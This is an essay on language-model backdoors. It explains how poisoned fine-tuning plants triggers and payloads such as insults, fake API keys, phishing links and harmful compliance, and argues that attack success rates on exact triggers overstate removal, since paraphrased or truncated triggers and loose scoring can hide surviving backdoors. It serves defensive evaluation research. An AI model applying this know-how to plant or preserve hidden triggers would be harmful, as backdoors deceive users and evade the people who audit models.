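# Why attack success rate on known triggers overstates backdoor removal in language models

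## Backdoors, their removal, and what the attack success rate measures

A backdoor in a language model is a learned rule that makes the model produce attacker-chosen behaviour when its input contains a trigger, and behave normally otherwise. The trigger is a string, style or condition in the input, such as a made-up word, a date at the top of the prompt or a topic. The payload is the behaviour the attacker chose, such as a fixed sentence, a refusal or insecure code. The model looks ordinary to users who never type the trigger and to testers who measure only its general quality.

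Li, Chen and colleagues give a simple example in *Simulate and Eliminate* (AAAI 2025). Their trigger was the phrase "Current year 2023", and their payload was the sentence "You are stupid". They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 4B, on public collections of instructions and answers after altering 5% of the training examples. The resulting models produced the insult at least 99.97% of the time when the prompt contained the phrase. In a further experiment on Qwen1.5, altering 0.5% of the examples was enough to bring the rate close to 100%.

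### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

The attack needs no special training procedure. Fine-tuning on pairs of a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$ adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss $-\sum \log \Pr(y \mid x)$, which makes the target responses more probable. The attacker adds pairs in which the prompt contains the trigger and the response contains the payload. Training makes these responses more probable in the same way as the normal ones, and the model can fit both kinds of pair only by learning to produce the payload when the trigger is present and a normal response otherwise.

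The clean training pairs determine how narrowly the backdoor applies. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) trained a model to write a fake API key into its code only when the prompt contained the trigger and also asked for code. They used 800 poisoned examples and 1,200 clean ones. The clean set included code requests without the trigger and triggered requests unrelated to code, each with a normal answer.

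Besides fine-tuning, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US research programme on the subject, lists pretraining, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the examples a user places in a prompt as points of entry for backdoors. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, adds direct changes to the weights. It also describes a realistic way to reach victims, in which an attacker trains a backdoored model and uploads it to a public platform, where others download it unaware of the backdoor.

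### Methods of removal

Backdoor removal, which many papers call purification, is any change to a trained model meant to disable its backdoor. The methods differ mainly in what the defender has to know.

Clean fine-tuning continues training on ordinary prompts with good answers, but these prompts barely activate the backdoor. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) found neurons in image and speech models that respond to triggered inputs but stay dormant on clean ones. A dormant neuron adds nothing to the loss on clean data, so training on that data is unlikely to change it much. In *Simulate and Eliminate*, the model still produced the insult on 95% to 100% of triggered prompts after clean fine-tuning.

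Overwrite fine-tuning, which the same paper introduced as OSFT, adds the true trigger to training prompts and pairs them with normal answers, so the defender must know the trigger. With 10,000 examples, it reduced the insult to at most 0.02% of triggered prompts.

Embedding-perturbation training doesn't need that knowledge. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) noticed in *BEEAR* that quite different triggers shift a model's internal representations in a fairly uniform way. Their method searches for a single artificial shift that pushes the model towards unwanted responses, trains the model to answer safely with that shift in place, and repeats the two steps.

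A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) found that the token's representation changes smoothly from layer to layer in a clean model but jumps when a trigger activates a backdoor. Their method, consistency regularisation, perturbs the input embeddings of clean examples to make such jumps larger, then fine-tunes the model to keep the representations in consecutive layers similar. It uses only 100 clean examples.

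Pruning deletes parts of the network. Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by average activity on clean inputs and removed the least active first, stopping when accuracy on clean inputs fell too far. For language models, Min and colleagues tested a simpler variant, which removes weights by magnitude. After pruning, Llama 2 7B still produced one attack's payload on 38.5% of triggered prompts, down from 65%.

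Weight editing replaces training with a calculation. The defender estimates which internal direction carries the backdoor, then alters selected weight matrices so that their outputs no longer have a component in that direction. Kim and colleagues' NEEDLE is one such method.

### The attack success rate

Papers judge nearly all of these methods by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the model produces the payload. Written out, it is an average of verdicts:

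$$\mathrm{ASR}(J, t, \theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(f_\theta(x_i \oplus t)\big)$$

Here $x_i \oplus t$ is the $i$-th test prompt with the trigger $t$ inserted, and $f_\theta$ returns the response of the model with weights $\theta$. The judge $J$ returns 1 if the response counts as the payload and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a list of keywords, a second model or a human reader.

The ASR is an average over prompts only, with the judge, the trigger and the weights held fixed. Harmful behaviour that the judge misses counts as zero, and another scoring rule could give a different ASR for the same responses. The trigger is almost always the known one, meaning the exact trigger used to plant the backdoor; a misspelt version would be a different $t$ with its own ASR. The weights are those of the model when it was tested, but people who download open models often fine-tune them further.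 An ASR of 0% therefore means that one judge found no payload in the responses to these prompts, with one trigger and one set of weights.

A model that never had a backdoor can still have a high attack success rate (ASR), so zero is not always the right baseline. The *BackdoorLLM* benchmark includes untouched models alongside the backdoored ones. When the payload was compliance with harmful requests, the untouched Mistral 7B scored 83.21% with a trigger in the prompt, because it complied with most such requests anyway. It scored 0.25% when the payload was a stock refusal. It is hard to say how low an ASR should be without a clean control, which is a comparable model that never had the backdoor and is put through the same tests.

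### Suppression and erasure

A model's ASR can fall because its backdoor was suppressed or because it was erased. Suppression stops the payload from appearing in tests but leaves the mechanism that produces it in the weights. Erasure removes that mechanism, so the model is no closer to the backdoor than one that never had it.

Overwrite fine-tuning could lead to either erasure or suppression. Suppose one part of the network recognises "Current year 2023" and another part produces the insult. Training on triggered prompts with normal answers might dismantle one or both parts (erasure), or it might leave them intact and add a rule that cancels the insult when that exact phrase appears (suppression). The training loss depends only on the probability of the normal answer, so it does not favour erasure over suppression. A low ASR on the known trigger does not show which one occurred, because the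 ASR falls to the level of a clean control after erasure and is low by definition after suppression.

In terms of probability, let $R$ be the result "low ASR on the known trigger". Then

$$\frac{P(\text{erasure} \mid R)}{P(\text{suppression} \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid \text{erasure})}{P(R \mid \text{suppression})} \times \frac{P(\text{erasure})}{P(\text{suppression})}$$

Both probabilities in the middle fraction are close to 1, so the fraction is too, and the test barely changes the odds. The test is still useful because a high ASR shows that the backdoor was not removed. A low ASR shows that the method did something, but it does not distinguish between the two remaining explanations.

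Researchers' formal goals leave the same gap. Kim and colleagues want the treated model to answer triggered prompts as the backdoored model answered the same prompts without the trigger. Zeng and colleagues want the model to behave the same with and without the trigger, wherever the trigger appears in the prompt. These goals are stricter than a low ASR because they concern the whole response and leave less to the judge. But they still constrain only outputs on a particular trigger, so suppressing the backdoor well would meet them. Some recent work measures behaviour and mechanism separately. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) removes one backdoor at a time from models that carry eight, and tracks both the ASR and a score computed from the model's activations on the trigger words.

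### Current practice: the NEEDLE study

Most evaluations measure only the ASR and general quality. The main result in *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) is an average ASR between 2.92% and 5.88% on three models, with triggers the length of a word, a sentence and a paragraph. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the mean ASR falls from 0.95 to 0.01 over twelve groups of tests. It puts this result under the heading "backdoor removal" but uses the word "suppression" in the text.

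NEEDLE, from October 2026, is a careful example of the same practice. In its threat model, the defender knows the trigger and how to insert it, and can read and change all the weights, but has neither the original model nor the poisoned data. Kim and colleagues leave finding triggers to other methods and offer theirs as the next step.

The experiments used backdoored versions of two instruction-tuned models of about four billion parameters, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. One type of trigger, BadNet, is the made-up word "BadMagic" placed in the prompt. The other, Sleeper, is a line at the start giving the current year, and is named after Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*. Each type was paired with three payloads, making six attacks on each model: the sentence "You are stupid!", a stock refusal, and a fake API key in code.

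The edit itself starts from 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger. At each layer, Kim and colleagues average the model's activations over its responses in the two conditions and take the difference, which after some cleaning gives a backdoor direction $b$. The obvious next step is to stop the layer from writing along $b$. They found that this also weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests, because $b$ overlaps with the directions that carry refusal. So they estimate four refusal directions, take the part $u$ of $b$ that lies outside them, and change each output matrix $W$ to

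$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u \rVert^{2}}$$

After this change, $b^{\top}W' = 0$, so the matrix contributes nothing along the backdoor direction, while its contribution along the refusal directions stays the same. The edit proceeds through layers 12 to 34 in order, with a small correction after each layer for the drift that earlier edits cause.

For the ASR, Kim and colleagues used 200 triggered prompts per attack. A response to the insult and refusal attacks counted as a success if it contained any keyword from a fixed list, and for the code attacks it had to contain the key itself. Four further measures covered side effects: how often the payload appears without the trigger, the change in general capability, the change in harmful responses, and how far the model's word-by-word predictions on clean prompts had moved. They compared NEEDLE with clean fine-tuning, overwrite fine-tuning,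 CROW and BD-VAX, a method that trains extra clean and backdoored copies of the model to locate suspicious components. The ASR figures for Gemma-3-4B, in per cent, are these:

| Attack | No defence | NEEDLE | Clean fine-tuning | Overwrite fine-tuning | CROW | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, BadNet | 100.00 | 3.00 | 22.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 15.00 |
| Insult, Sleeper | 100.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
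| Refusal, BadNet | 100.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.50 | 24.50 | 96.50 |
| Refusal, Sleeper | 100.00 | 6.50 | 100.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 71.50 |
| API key, BadNet | 98.50 | 0.00 | 98.00 | 84.00 | 2.50 | 29.50 |
| API key, Sleeper | 98.50 | 0.00 | 95.00 | 91.50 | 0.00 | 12.50 |
| Mean | 99.50 | 1.67 | 69.25 | 29.42 | 5.00 | 37.58 |
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 2.41 | 41.56 | 41.31 | 8.77 | 34.64 |

NEEDLE has the lowest mean. It reduced Gemma's capability by an average of 0.48% relative to the backdoored model, compared with 14.80% for CROW.

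The large standard deviations reflect the spread over the six attacks rather than measurement noise, and they can be reproduced from the rows above. Clean fine-tuning completely removed the insult payload with one trigger and had no effect on the refusal payload, so its mean ASR of 69.25% lies between two kinds of outcome. The mean of 29.42% for overwrite fine-tuning is even more misleading, because four of the six models had an ASR of 0.5% or below and the other two had an ASR of 84% or above.

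In those two failures, Kim and colleagues ran overwrite fine-tuning with 100 general instruction examples, but their API-key backdoor acts only on requests for code. The backdoored model already gave normal answers to triggered prompts that did not ask for code, because its poisoned training set had trained it to do so. Most of the overwriting examples therefore probably taught it nothing new. A removal method can miss the condition under which a backdoor acts even when it uses the exact trigger.

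A result on one model also only weakly predicts the result on another. The mean attack success rate after CROW was 5.00% on Gemma but 63.25% on Qwen. After NEEDLE, the mean was 1.67% on Gemma and 5.00% on Qwen, and the highest single rate was 15.50%, for the refusal payload with the Sleeper trigger on Qwen. Kim and colleagues expected this case to be difficult because the payload is itself a refusal and the edit is designed to protect the directions that carry refusals.

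It is unclear whether NEEDLE erases a backdoor or suppresses it, but some features of the method suggest suppression. The edit does not change layers 1 to 11, so they process a triggered prompt exactly as before, and any part of the backdoor in those layers survives. When Kim and colleagues extended the edit to all 34 layers of Gemma, on the insult with the BadNet trigger, the ASR fell from 3% to 0% but the capability loss rose from 0.21% to 4.05%. They also plotted activations before and after the edit and found that those for triggered prompts had moved back among those for untriggered ones. However, one axis of the plot is the backdoor direction, and the edit stops most layers from writing along that direction, so some of the movement follows from the edit itself.

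In the appendices, NEEDLE brought the ASR of a larger model, Gemma-3-12B, from 100% to 0.50%. On backdoors planted by training all the weights instead of a small adapter, it lowered ASR to 5.00% on Gemma and 2.00% on Qwen. Other experiments vary how the method estimates the backdoor direction and how it fits its corrections. All of these experiments use the trigger that planted the backdoor. There is no test with a partial, reordered, misspelt or paraphrased trigger, and none after further training of the treated model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the second omission in their limitations, leaving to future work whether the removal persists under later fine-tuning or renewed poisoning, and whether a model can relearn a removed backdoor.

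## How the scoring of outputs hides a backdoor that still acts

The simplest way to compute the ASR is to search each response for the exact words of the payload. This works well on a freshly backdoored model, which has learned the payload word for word, but a removal method can change the wording. Suppose the payload was "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." and the treated model answers "We are sorry. We cannot help with that." The model still refuses a harmless question, but the search finds no match, so the response counts as a successful removal.

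In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) scored one of their backdoors this way. They planted it in two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with a poisoning rate of 10%. The trigger was "Current year: 2024" at the start of the prompt, and the payload was the refusal above. An attack counted as successful only if the response contained that fixed phrase. Their appendix spells the phrase with "cannot" in the scoring rule but with "can not" in a sample of poisoned data, and a literal search for one would miss the other.

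The same paper scores other payloads by other rules, and each rule can misjudge a treated model. One backdoor makes the model label sports stories as "World" news, so a treated model that labelled them "Business" would count as cured. Another makes the model comply with harmful requests. The paper counts this attack as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusals, so a treated model that produced gibberish would count as still backdoored. Damage to the model can therefore lower one ASR and raise another. The field also has no common standard. Abad and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found significant inconsistencies in their metrics and experimental set-ups.

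### Two removal methods scored by exact match

Yu and colleagues looked for the backdoor in the attention heads, the units within each layer that carry information between tokens. They averaged each head's output over triggered prompts. They then ran the model on clean prompts, replaced one head's output at a time with its triggered average, and measured how much more probable the payload became:

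$$\mathrm{CIE} = P(y' \mid x,\, a = \bar{a})^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

Here $x$ is a clean prompt, $y'$ is the payload, $|y'|$ is its length in tokens, $a$ is the head's output and $\bar{a}$ is that output's average over triggered prompts. The exponent turns the probability of the whole payload into an average per token. Heads that score high across many prompts contribute most to the backdoor.

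The first removal method ablates the top-ranked heads by setting their outputs to zero. The second sums the triggered averages of the top 32 heads, about 3% of all heads, into a "backdoor vector". It then subtracts this vector from the model's internal state at one layer. Yu and colleagues tried the subtraction at different layers and reported the lowest ASR.

Ablating 32 heads lowered the attack success rate for the refusal payload from 100% to 69.53% on Llama-2 and to 90.62% on Qwen2.5. The vector lowered it much further, to 4.69% on Llama-2 and 25.00% on Qwen2.5. Vectors built from 32 random heads left it at 89.84% and 93.36%, so the chosen heads matter for producing the exact phrase. These rates don't show what the models wrote when they didn't produce that phrase.

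### What the models wrote instead

In 2026 a researcher reproduced both methods on both models as a course project and sorted the responses by what they contained. The test used 256 prompts that had played no part in the fine-tuning. The exact-match results were close to the published ones on Llama-2, where ablating 32 heads gave an ASR of 65.23%. Each response then received one of four labels:

- Good: an appropriate and accurate answer.
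- Strange: an appropriate answer with irrelevant material or minor typos.
- Wrong: an answer that contains a falsehood, misses the question or ignores an instruction.
- Refused: an explicit refusal or a made-up excuse.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, assigned the labels. It saw all the responses to a given prompt together, so that near-identical responses would get the same label. The researcher also labelled 280 responses by hand and agreed with Gemini on 256 of them, or 91.4%. After rereading the 24 disagreements, the researcher blamed Gemini for 13 and themselves for 11, which gives accuracies of 95.4% and 96.1%. Those two figures are a little generous, because they assume that every shared label was correct and because one party to the disagreements settled them. But even an error rate of 9% is small beside the differences that the labels revealed:

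| Method and model | Success by exact match | Success by the new labels | What the new figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, Llama-2 | 30% | 1% | Responses that are not refusals |
| Vector, Llama-2 | 95% | 46% | Good answers regained |
| Vector, Qwen2.5 | 75% | 28% | Good answers regained |

After the ablation on Llama-2, 167 of the 256 responses contained the exact payload and another 58 contained some variation of "We are sorry". Counting refusals with other wording, about 99% of the responses were refusals. The ablation changed the wording of about a third of the responses but rarely produced a helpful answer. On Qwen2.5, it produced more good answers but also more wrong ones.

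Subtracting the vector at layer 20 of Llama-2 gave its best result by ASR. But 69.5% of the responses were then "Sorry. I can not help with that.", so for most prompts the method had removed little more than the words "I am".

### The behavioural attack success rate

To put the loss of useful answers into one number, the researcher defined a behavioural attack success rate (BASR):

$$\mathrm{BASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers after removal}}{\text{share of good answers expected}}$$

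The numerator comes from triggered prompts. The denominator is the share of good answers expected when the trigger has no effect. It was 65.63% for Llama-2 and 73.83% for Qwen2.5, below 100% because both models also make mistakes on ordinary prompts. If a random half of a model's responses turned into refusals worded differently from the payload, the ASR would be 0% and the BASR would be 50%.

At its best layer, the vector raised the share of good answers on Llama-2 to 30.47%, so the BASR fell from 100% before removal to $1 - 30.47/65.63 = 53.6\%$. This drop is the 46% in the table. For Qwen2.5, the same calculation gives $1 - 20.70/73.83 = 72.0\%$, down from 99.47%.

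The best layer for Llama-2 also changed, from layer 20 by exact match to layer 11 by good answers. Layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers as layer 20 and fewer than half as many refusals. The drop from 95% to 46% therefore compares two different layers, each chosen as the best by its own measure. At layer 20, only about 3% of the answers can have been good, which puts the BASR at roughly 95%. A defender who chose the layer by exact-match ASR would have seen 95% success but regained only about 5% of the useful answers.

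A reviewer for the ICLR 2026 conference, which rejected *Backdoor Attribution*, had made the related objection that reducing the ASR to zero is trivial if the model no longer has to be useful. The paper, by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, later appeared at ICML as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. Its abstract still describes the effect of both methods only in terms of ASR.

### Separating a surviving backdoor from damage

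The BASR has a weakness of its own. It rises whenever a triggered prompt gets a worse answer, whether the backdoor survived or the removal damaged the model. Let $G_0$ be the share of good answers on untriggered prompts before removal, $G_1$ the same share after removal, and $T_1$ the share on triggered prompts after removal. Then

$$1 - \mathrm{BASR} = \frac{T_1}{G_0} = \frac{G_1}{G_0} \times \frac{T_1}{G_1}$$

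The factor $G_1/G_0$ measures damage, because it involves no trigger, and $T_1/G_1$ measures how much the trigger still harms the treated model. The Llama-2 result gives only their product, 0.464. If the vector had also lowered the share of good answers on untriggered prompts to 30.47%, the trigger would no longer affect the share of good answers, and the whole BASR would be damage. If the untriggered share had stayed at 65.63%, the whole BASR would be due to the trigger.

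The researcher tested the ablation on untriggered prompts and found damage. Qwen2.5 began to lose good answers with two heads ablated, but its exact-match ASR began to fall only at four. Both models also started to refuse some ordinary requests. There are no results on untriggered prompts for the vector, so the figures of 46% and 28% cannot be divided between the two causes. The responses at layer 20 still point to a surviving backdoor, because general damage would be unlikely to produce a shortened copy of the payload in 69.5% of cases. But since ablation caused refusals without a trigger, it is worth checking whether the vector does too.

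A clean control would help separate damage caused by the operation from the effects of any remaining backdoor. The tester would fine-tune the original model on the same data without the poisoned examples, then ablate the same heads or subtract the same vector at the same layer. Both models would answer the same prompts with and without the trigger. If the control answers untriggered prompts worse after the operation, the operation itself is harmful. If the trigger reduces the number of good answers more in the backdoored model than in the control after the operation, some of the backdoor remains. The control would also provide a fairer value for the expected share of good answers, because the backdoor fine-tuning itself had made Qwen2.5 worse. Yu and colleagues tested random-head vectors, which partly control for the operation, but scored them only by the exact phrase.

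Measuring damage on untriggered inputs is useful even without a control, if the tester reports it for each backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* measures this damage by showing a judge model the poisoned and treated models' answers to the same clean prompt, in random order, and having it rate each from 1 to 5. The mean rating over twelve groups of tests hardly changed, from 3.57 to 3.56. But in one group, where the backdoor inserted chosen content into Dream-7B's answers, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 1% and the rating fell from 3.76 to 3.38.

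The re-evaluation is narrow evidence. It is one person's work on two models from 2023 and 2024, with a single payload and two methods that Yu and colleagues developed mainly to study how backdoors work. One clear case is enough to prove that exact matching can fail badly, but it provides little evidence of how often published results contain the same error. This particular failure is also easy to avoid. A search for the word "sorry" would have caught both of the common rewordings, and the keyword lists in the NEEDLE study apply the same approach more broadly.

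The BASR's reliability also depends on the payload. Counting good answers works when the payload is a refusal, because a refusal can't also be a good answer. But if the payload is a fake API key inside otherwise correct code, a judge that hasn't been given the payload might label the response "Good", so it must be told what to look for. In the masked diffusion study, the judge model receives the text of the payload and decides whether the response conveys its intent, counting paraphrases, translations and recognisable fragments. It counts an empty answer as no payload, so damage has to be measured separately here too.

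### Payloads that appear without the trigger

Scoring can also err in the other direction and count behaviour that the backdoor did not cause. The models in the masked diffusion study start from a fully masked answer and fill in the tokens over several steps, in any order. One backdoor, planted in LLaDA-8B, makes the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt begins with "sudo". The poisoned model complied with 89 of 100 harmful requests when the trigger was present, and with 18 of the same 100 when it was absent.

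An ASR of 89% therefore overstates what the trigger does. If the trigger never turns compliance into refusal, it changed the outcome for 71% of the requests. Among the requests that the model would otherwise have refused, the share is

$$\frac{0.89 - 0.18}{1 - 0.18} = 0.87$$

The correction is small here because the ASR is high. It matters much more after removal, when the remaining ASR may be no larger than the rate without a trigger. An ASR of 15% on this model could come entirely from requests that it would answer without the trigger, even though it would look like a partly surviving backdoor.

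The ASR after removal was 5%. The removal method trains the model to respond to triggered prompts as the poisoned model responded to the same prompts without the trigger, so a perfect result would be close to 18%. With 100 requests in each condition, the gap is about three standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance. The removal probably made the model more inclined to refuse in general. Measuring compliance without the trigger after removal would have shown whether it did, but the study measured this only before removal.

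The source of the 18% is also uncertain. The study attributes it to the model's own willingness to comply rather than to the backdoor, which is plausible because the rate for the other three payloads on LLaDA-8B was zero. But poisoning a model with examples of harmful compliance could also weaken its refusals with or without the trigger. Testing the original LLaDA-8B on the same 100 requests would distinguish these two explanations.

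When a trigger has a meaning of its own, the payload rate without the trigger is not a sufficient baseline. Suppose an attacker backdoors a film review classifier to output "positive" whenever a review contains the sentence "I love this movie". Adding that sentence to a negative review may change the label even in a model that never had a backdoor. The classifier would rarely label untriggered negative reviews "positive", so the baseline would be near zero and the ASR would still be too high. Only a clean control model that receives the trigger can show how much of the effect comes from the ordinary meaning of the words.

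## Partial, reordered and paraphrased triggers

The attack success rate (ASR) is also measured with a fixed trigger, but a backdoored model may respond to other strings too. If no training example contains only half of the trigger or a synonym of it, the model's response to such inputs depends on how it generalises from the training data.

### Why a backdoor covers a region of inputs

A language model does not compare its input with a stored string. It represents each token by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and combines the embeddings layer by layer. Words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings. The probability of the payload changes continuously with these numbers, so a string with a representation close to the trigger's tends to produce the payload as well. For a chosen level $\tau$, such as 50%, the strings that activate the backdoor form a region:

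$$R_\tau = \{\, s : \mathrm{ASR}(J, s, \theta) \ge \tau \,\}$$

A backdoor can respond to variations of its trigger, and a test on the known trigger alone does not show how wide the range of working variations is. Microsoft researchers have observed such fuzzy triggers, but how fuzzy they are differs between backdoors because it depends on the training data.

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained models that scored almost the same on the exact trigger but differed in how often part of it worked. Their main trigger was the name "James Bond", which made Llama 3.2-3B misclassify a text. They trained one version of the model on additional two-word triggers whose embeddings were very close to those of "James Bond", and another on additional triggers whose embeddings were more distant. The ASR of the full name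 was 88.16% in the first version and 88.21% in the second, but the ASR of "James" alone was 70.90% in the first and 43.00% in the second. Training on several similar triggers apparently led the model to learn what they had in common.

Clean examples can limit the set of inputs that activate a backdoor, just as they limited the API-key backdoor to requests for code. If "James" also appears in ordinary training texts with correct labels, training penalises a backdoor that responds to "James" alone.

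### Kinds of variant

A trigger variant is an altered form of the known trigger. The examples below all start from the trigger "tell me seriously", placed at the end of a film review.

| Variant | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts off the start or the end | "tell me serious" |
| Single word | Keeps one word or token | "seriously" |
| Reordering | Keeps the words but changes their order | "seriously tell me" |
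| Misspelling | Adds, drops or changes letters | "tell me seriosly" |
| Synonym | Replaces a word with one of similar meaning | "tell me earnestly" |
| Paraphrase | Makes the same request in other words | "please give a serious answer" |
| Change of position | Moves the unchanged trigger | The phrase at the start of the review |

A variant that looks similar to the trigger to a human reader may be less similar as input to the model. Tokenisers split text into common fragments, so removing one letter can change the fragments on both sides of the gap.

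### Missing words and changed order

The phrase "tell me seriously" comes from Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small, which has 80 million parameters, to label short film reviews from the SST2 dataset as positive or negative. They added the phrase to 5% of the positive training reviews without changing the labels, so the model learned to associate the phrase with a positive label. The ASR is the share of negative reviews that the model labels positive when the phrase is present.

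The ASR was 99.23% with the whole phrase at the end of the review and 20.94% with only the word "seriously". A model fine-tuned without poisoning labelled 9.87% of negative reviews positive when they contained the full phrase, so the single word probably had only a small effect. A different model trained with "Seriously" as its whole trigger had an ASR of 93.86%, so the word can serve as a trigger, but the model trained on the three-word phrase learned to rely on more than the last word.

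Single words kept more of their effect in the "James Bond" study. Sivapiromrat and colleagues put the name into 3% of the training examples and changed their labels. In the model trained on this trigger alone, the ASR was 86.76% for the full name, 42.73% for "James" and 40.76% for "Bond". They measured a base rate of about 20% using "Tom Jerry", which was not a trigger. Each word alone therefore raised the error rate by about 20 points, while the full name raised it by about 67. "Bond James" worked much less well than "James Bond", so the model had learned the order as well as the words. Similar names such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" were also less effective than the original but still had a noticeable effect.

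A longer trigger can lose a word and remain strong. Raghuram and colleagues trained another model on Yelp and IMDB reviews with the trigger "Give your honest opinion." They tested seven forms of it on several collections of reviews, including SST2 and Yelp. The ASR figures are in per cent:

| Text added to the review | SST2 | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Give your honest opinion. | 100.00 | 99.98 |
| Give your sincere opinion. | 99.78 | 96.65 |
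| Give your truthful opinion. | 99.67 | 93.56 |
| Give your candid opinion. | 95.61 | 66.70 |
| Give your honest | 90.68 | 50.45 |
| honest opinion | 87.94 | 38.24 |
| Give your opinion | 64.47 | 17.75 |

The exact trigger works equally well on SST2 and Yelp, but the incomplete triggers work much better on SST2. Its reviews are short, so the trigger may have more influence on the representation of the whole input. Removing "honest" also lowers the success rate more than removing "opinion". With the exact phrase, a model fine-tuned on the same kinds of review without poisoning had attack success rates of 16.45% on SST2 and 4.54% on Yelp. Even the weakest variant stayed well above these rates on the poisoned model.

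### Synonyms and paraphrases

In the model trained on "tell me seriously", synonyms of "honest" worked well as replacements for the last word, but it is hard to predict from a dictionary which synonyms will work. "Earnestly" gave an ASR of 97.48% on SST2 and "sincerely" gave 90.68%, but "solemnly" gave only 16.34%, less than "seriously" on its own. The paper's text lists "solemnly" among the effective substitutes, which contradicts its own results.

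Paraphrases vary even more. In *The Philosopher's Stone*, Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that users can download and attach to a language model. The trigger was the sentence "Please tell me more about that.", and the payload was a link to a fake phishing site. They asked ChatGPT for 20 paraphrases that a user might plausibly type and counted how often the response to each contained the link.

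The exact trigger produced the link about 90% of the time. The ten paraphrases that began with "Please" averaged 80.77%, and the other ten averaged 46.00%. Dong and colleagues describe the second group as questions, but three of them are statements, such as "I'd like to know more about that." This statement produced the link 82.24% of the time, compared with 5.60% for the question "Can you give me a bit more insight?"

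Grammatical form may not be the main reason for the difference. In the second group, only two paraphrases contain the words "more about", which also appear in the trigger. They scored 82.24% and 67.18%, and none of the other eight scored above 51.54%. Every paraphrase in the "Please" group shares at least that word with the trigger. Testing questions and statements that share the same number of words with the trigger would separate the effects of form and wording.

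In another experiment, Dong and colleagues used a whole command as the trigger, a request to download and install a code editor. The payload was a command that fetched and ran an attacker's script. They tested 100 rephrasings of the request, and the adapter trained on the most poisoned data produced the malicious download in 99% of cases. It never did so on 100 unrelated commands. Its training included no clean examples of tool use, so nothing taught it to distinguish the trigger from similar requests.

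### Changes of position

Moving the trigger can weaken or strengthen a backdoor. Raghuram and colleagues trained separate models with the trigger "tell me seriously" in different places and tested each model with the phrase in every place. When they trained with the phrase at the end of the review, the ASR on SST2 was 99.23% when tested with it at the end, 67.87% at the start and 35.20% at a random point.

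When Raghuram and colleagues trained a model with the trigger phrase after the tenth word, the attack success rate (ASR) was 84.87% with the phrase in that position and 96.60% with it at the end. So even before any backdoor removal, the trigger worked better at the end than in the position used for training. They suggest this may be because a phrase in the middle of a sentence fits badly with the text around it.

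### Truncated triggers on chat models

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, reached a stronger conclusion: that a trigger's effect is "largely invariant" to its form and position. They backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct so that a trigger would make the models comply with harmful requests. They then cut each trigger in ten ways, from the front or the back, and tested every version on 50 requests. For example, they cut "BadMagic" to "BadMag", "Magic" and "gic". The averages in this table are calculated from their individual results, in per cent:

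| Model and trigger | Whole trigger | Mean of ten truncations | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, "BadMagic" | 70 | 43.2 | 32 and 66 |
| Llama-2, "Discussing OpenAI" | 66 | 54.6 | 36 and 70 |
| Llama-2, "Current year: 2024" | 66 | 52.8 | 30 and 70 |
| Qwen2.5, "BadMagic" | 50 | 27.8 | 6 and 48 |
| Qwen2.5, "Discussing OpenAI" | 38 | 35.4 | 22 and 44 |
| Qwen2.5, "Current year: 2024" | 58 | 36.6 | 20 and 60 |

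These results support the claim that many truncated triggers still work, but not the stronger claim of invariance. On Qwen2.5, the ASR fell from 50% for "BadMagic" to 6% for "gic". Position sometimes mattered too. On Llama-2, "Discussing OpenAI" had an ASR of 66% before the request and 18% after it. With 50 requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so small differences in the table could be due to chance, including those where a truncated trigger had a higher ASR than the whole one.

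Li and colleagues also list no rate for the same requests without a trigger. Every truncation on Llama-2 scored at least 30%. If the model would have complied with 30% of the requests without a trigger, the weakest truncations had no effect. The fine-tuning may have made the models more compliant in general, because the harmful requests used to implant the backdoor all contained the trigger, and Li and colleagues do not mention any untriggered harmful requests paired with refusals.

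### Why the results disagree

The payload accounts for part of the disagreement. Some payloads often appear without the trigger, but Dong and colleagues' adapters of this type produced the phishing link on at most 0.39% of clean questions. An ASR of 5.60% is therefore evidence of a backdoor when the payload is the link, but not when it is a wrong label and the model's error rate is 20%.

The studies also removed different amounts of the trigger. "Seriously" is one word of a three-word trigger, and "Give your honest" is three words of a four-word trigger. A long trigger contains several cues, and the model can respond to those that remain. When the trigger is a full sentence, a paraphrase may keep its meaning, its grammar and several of its words.

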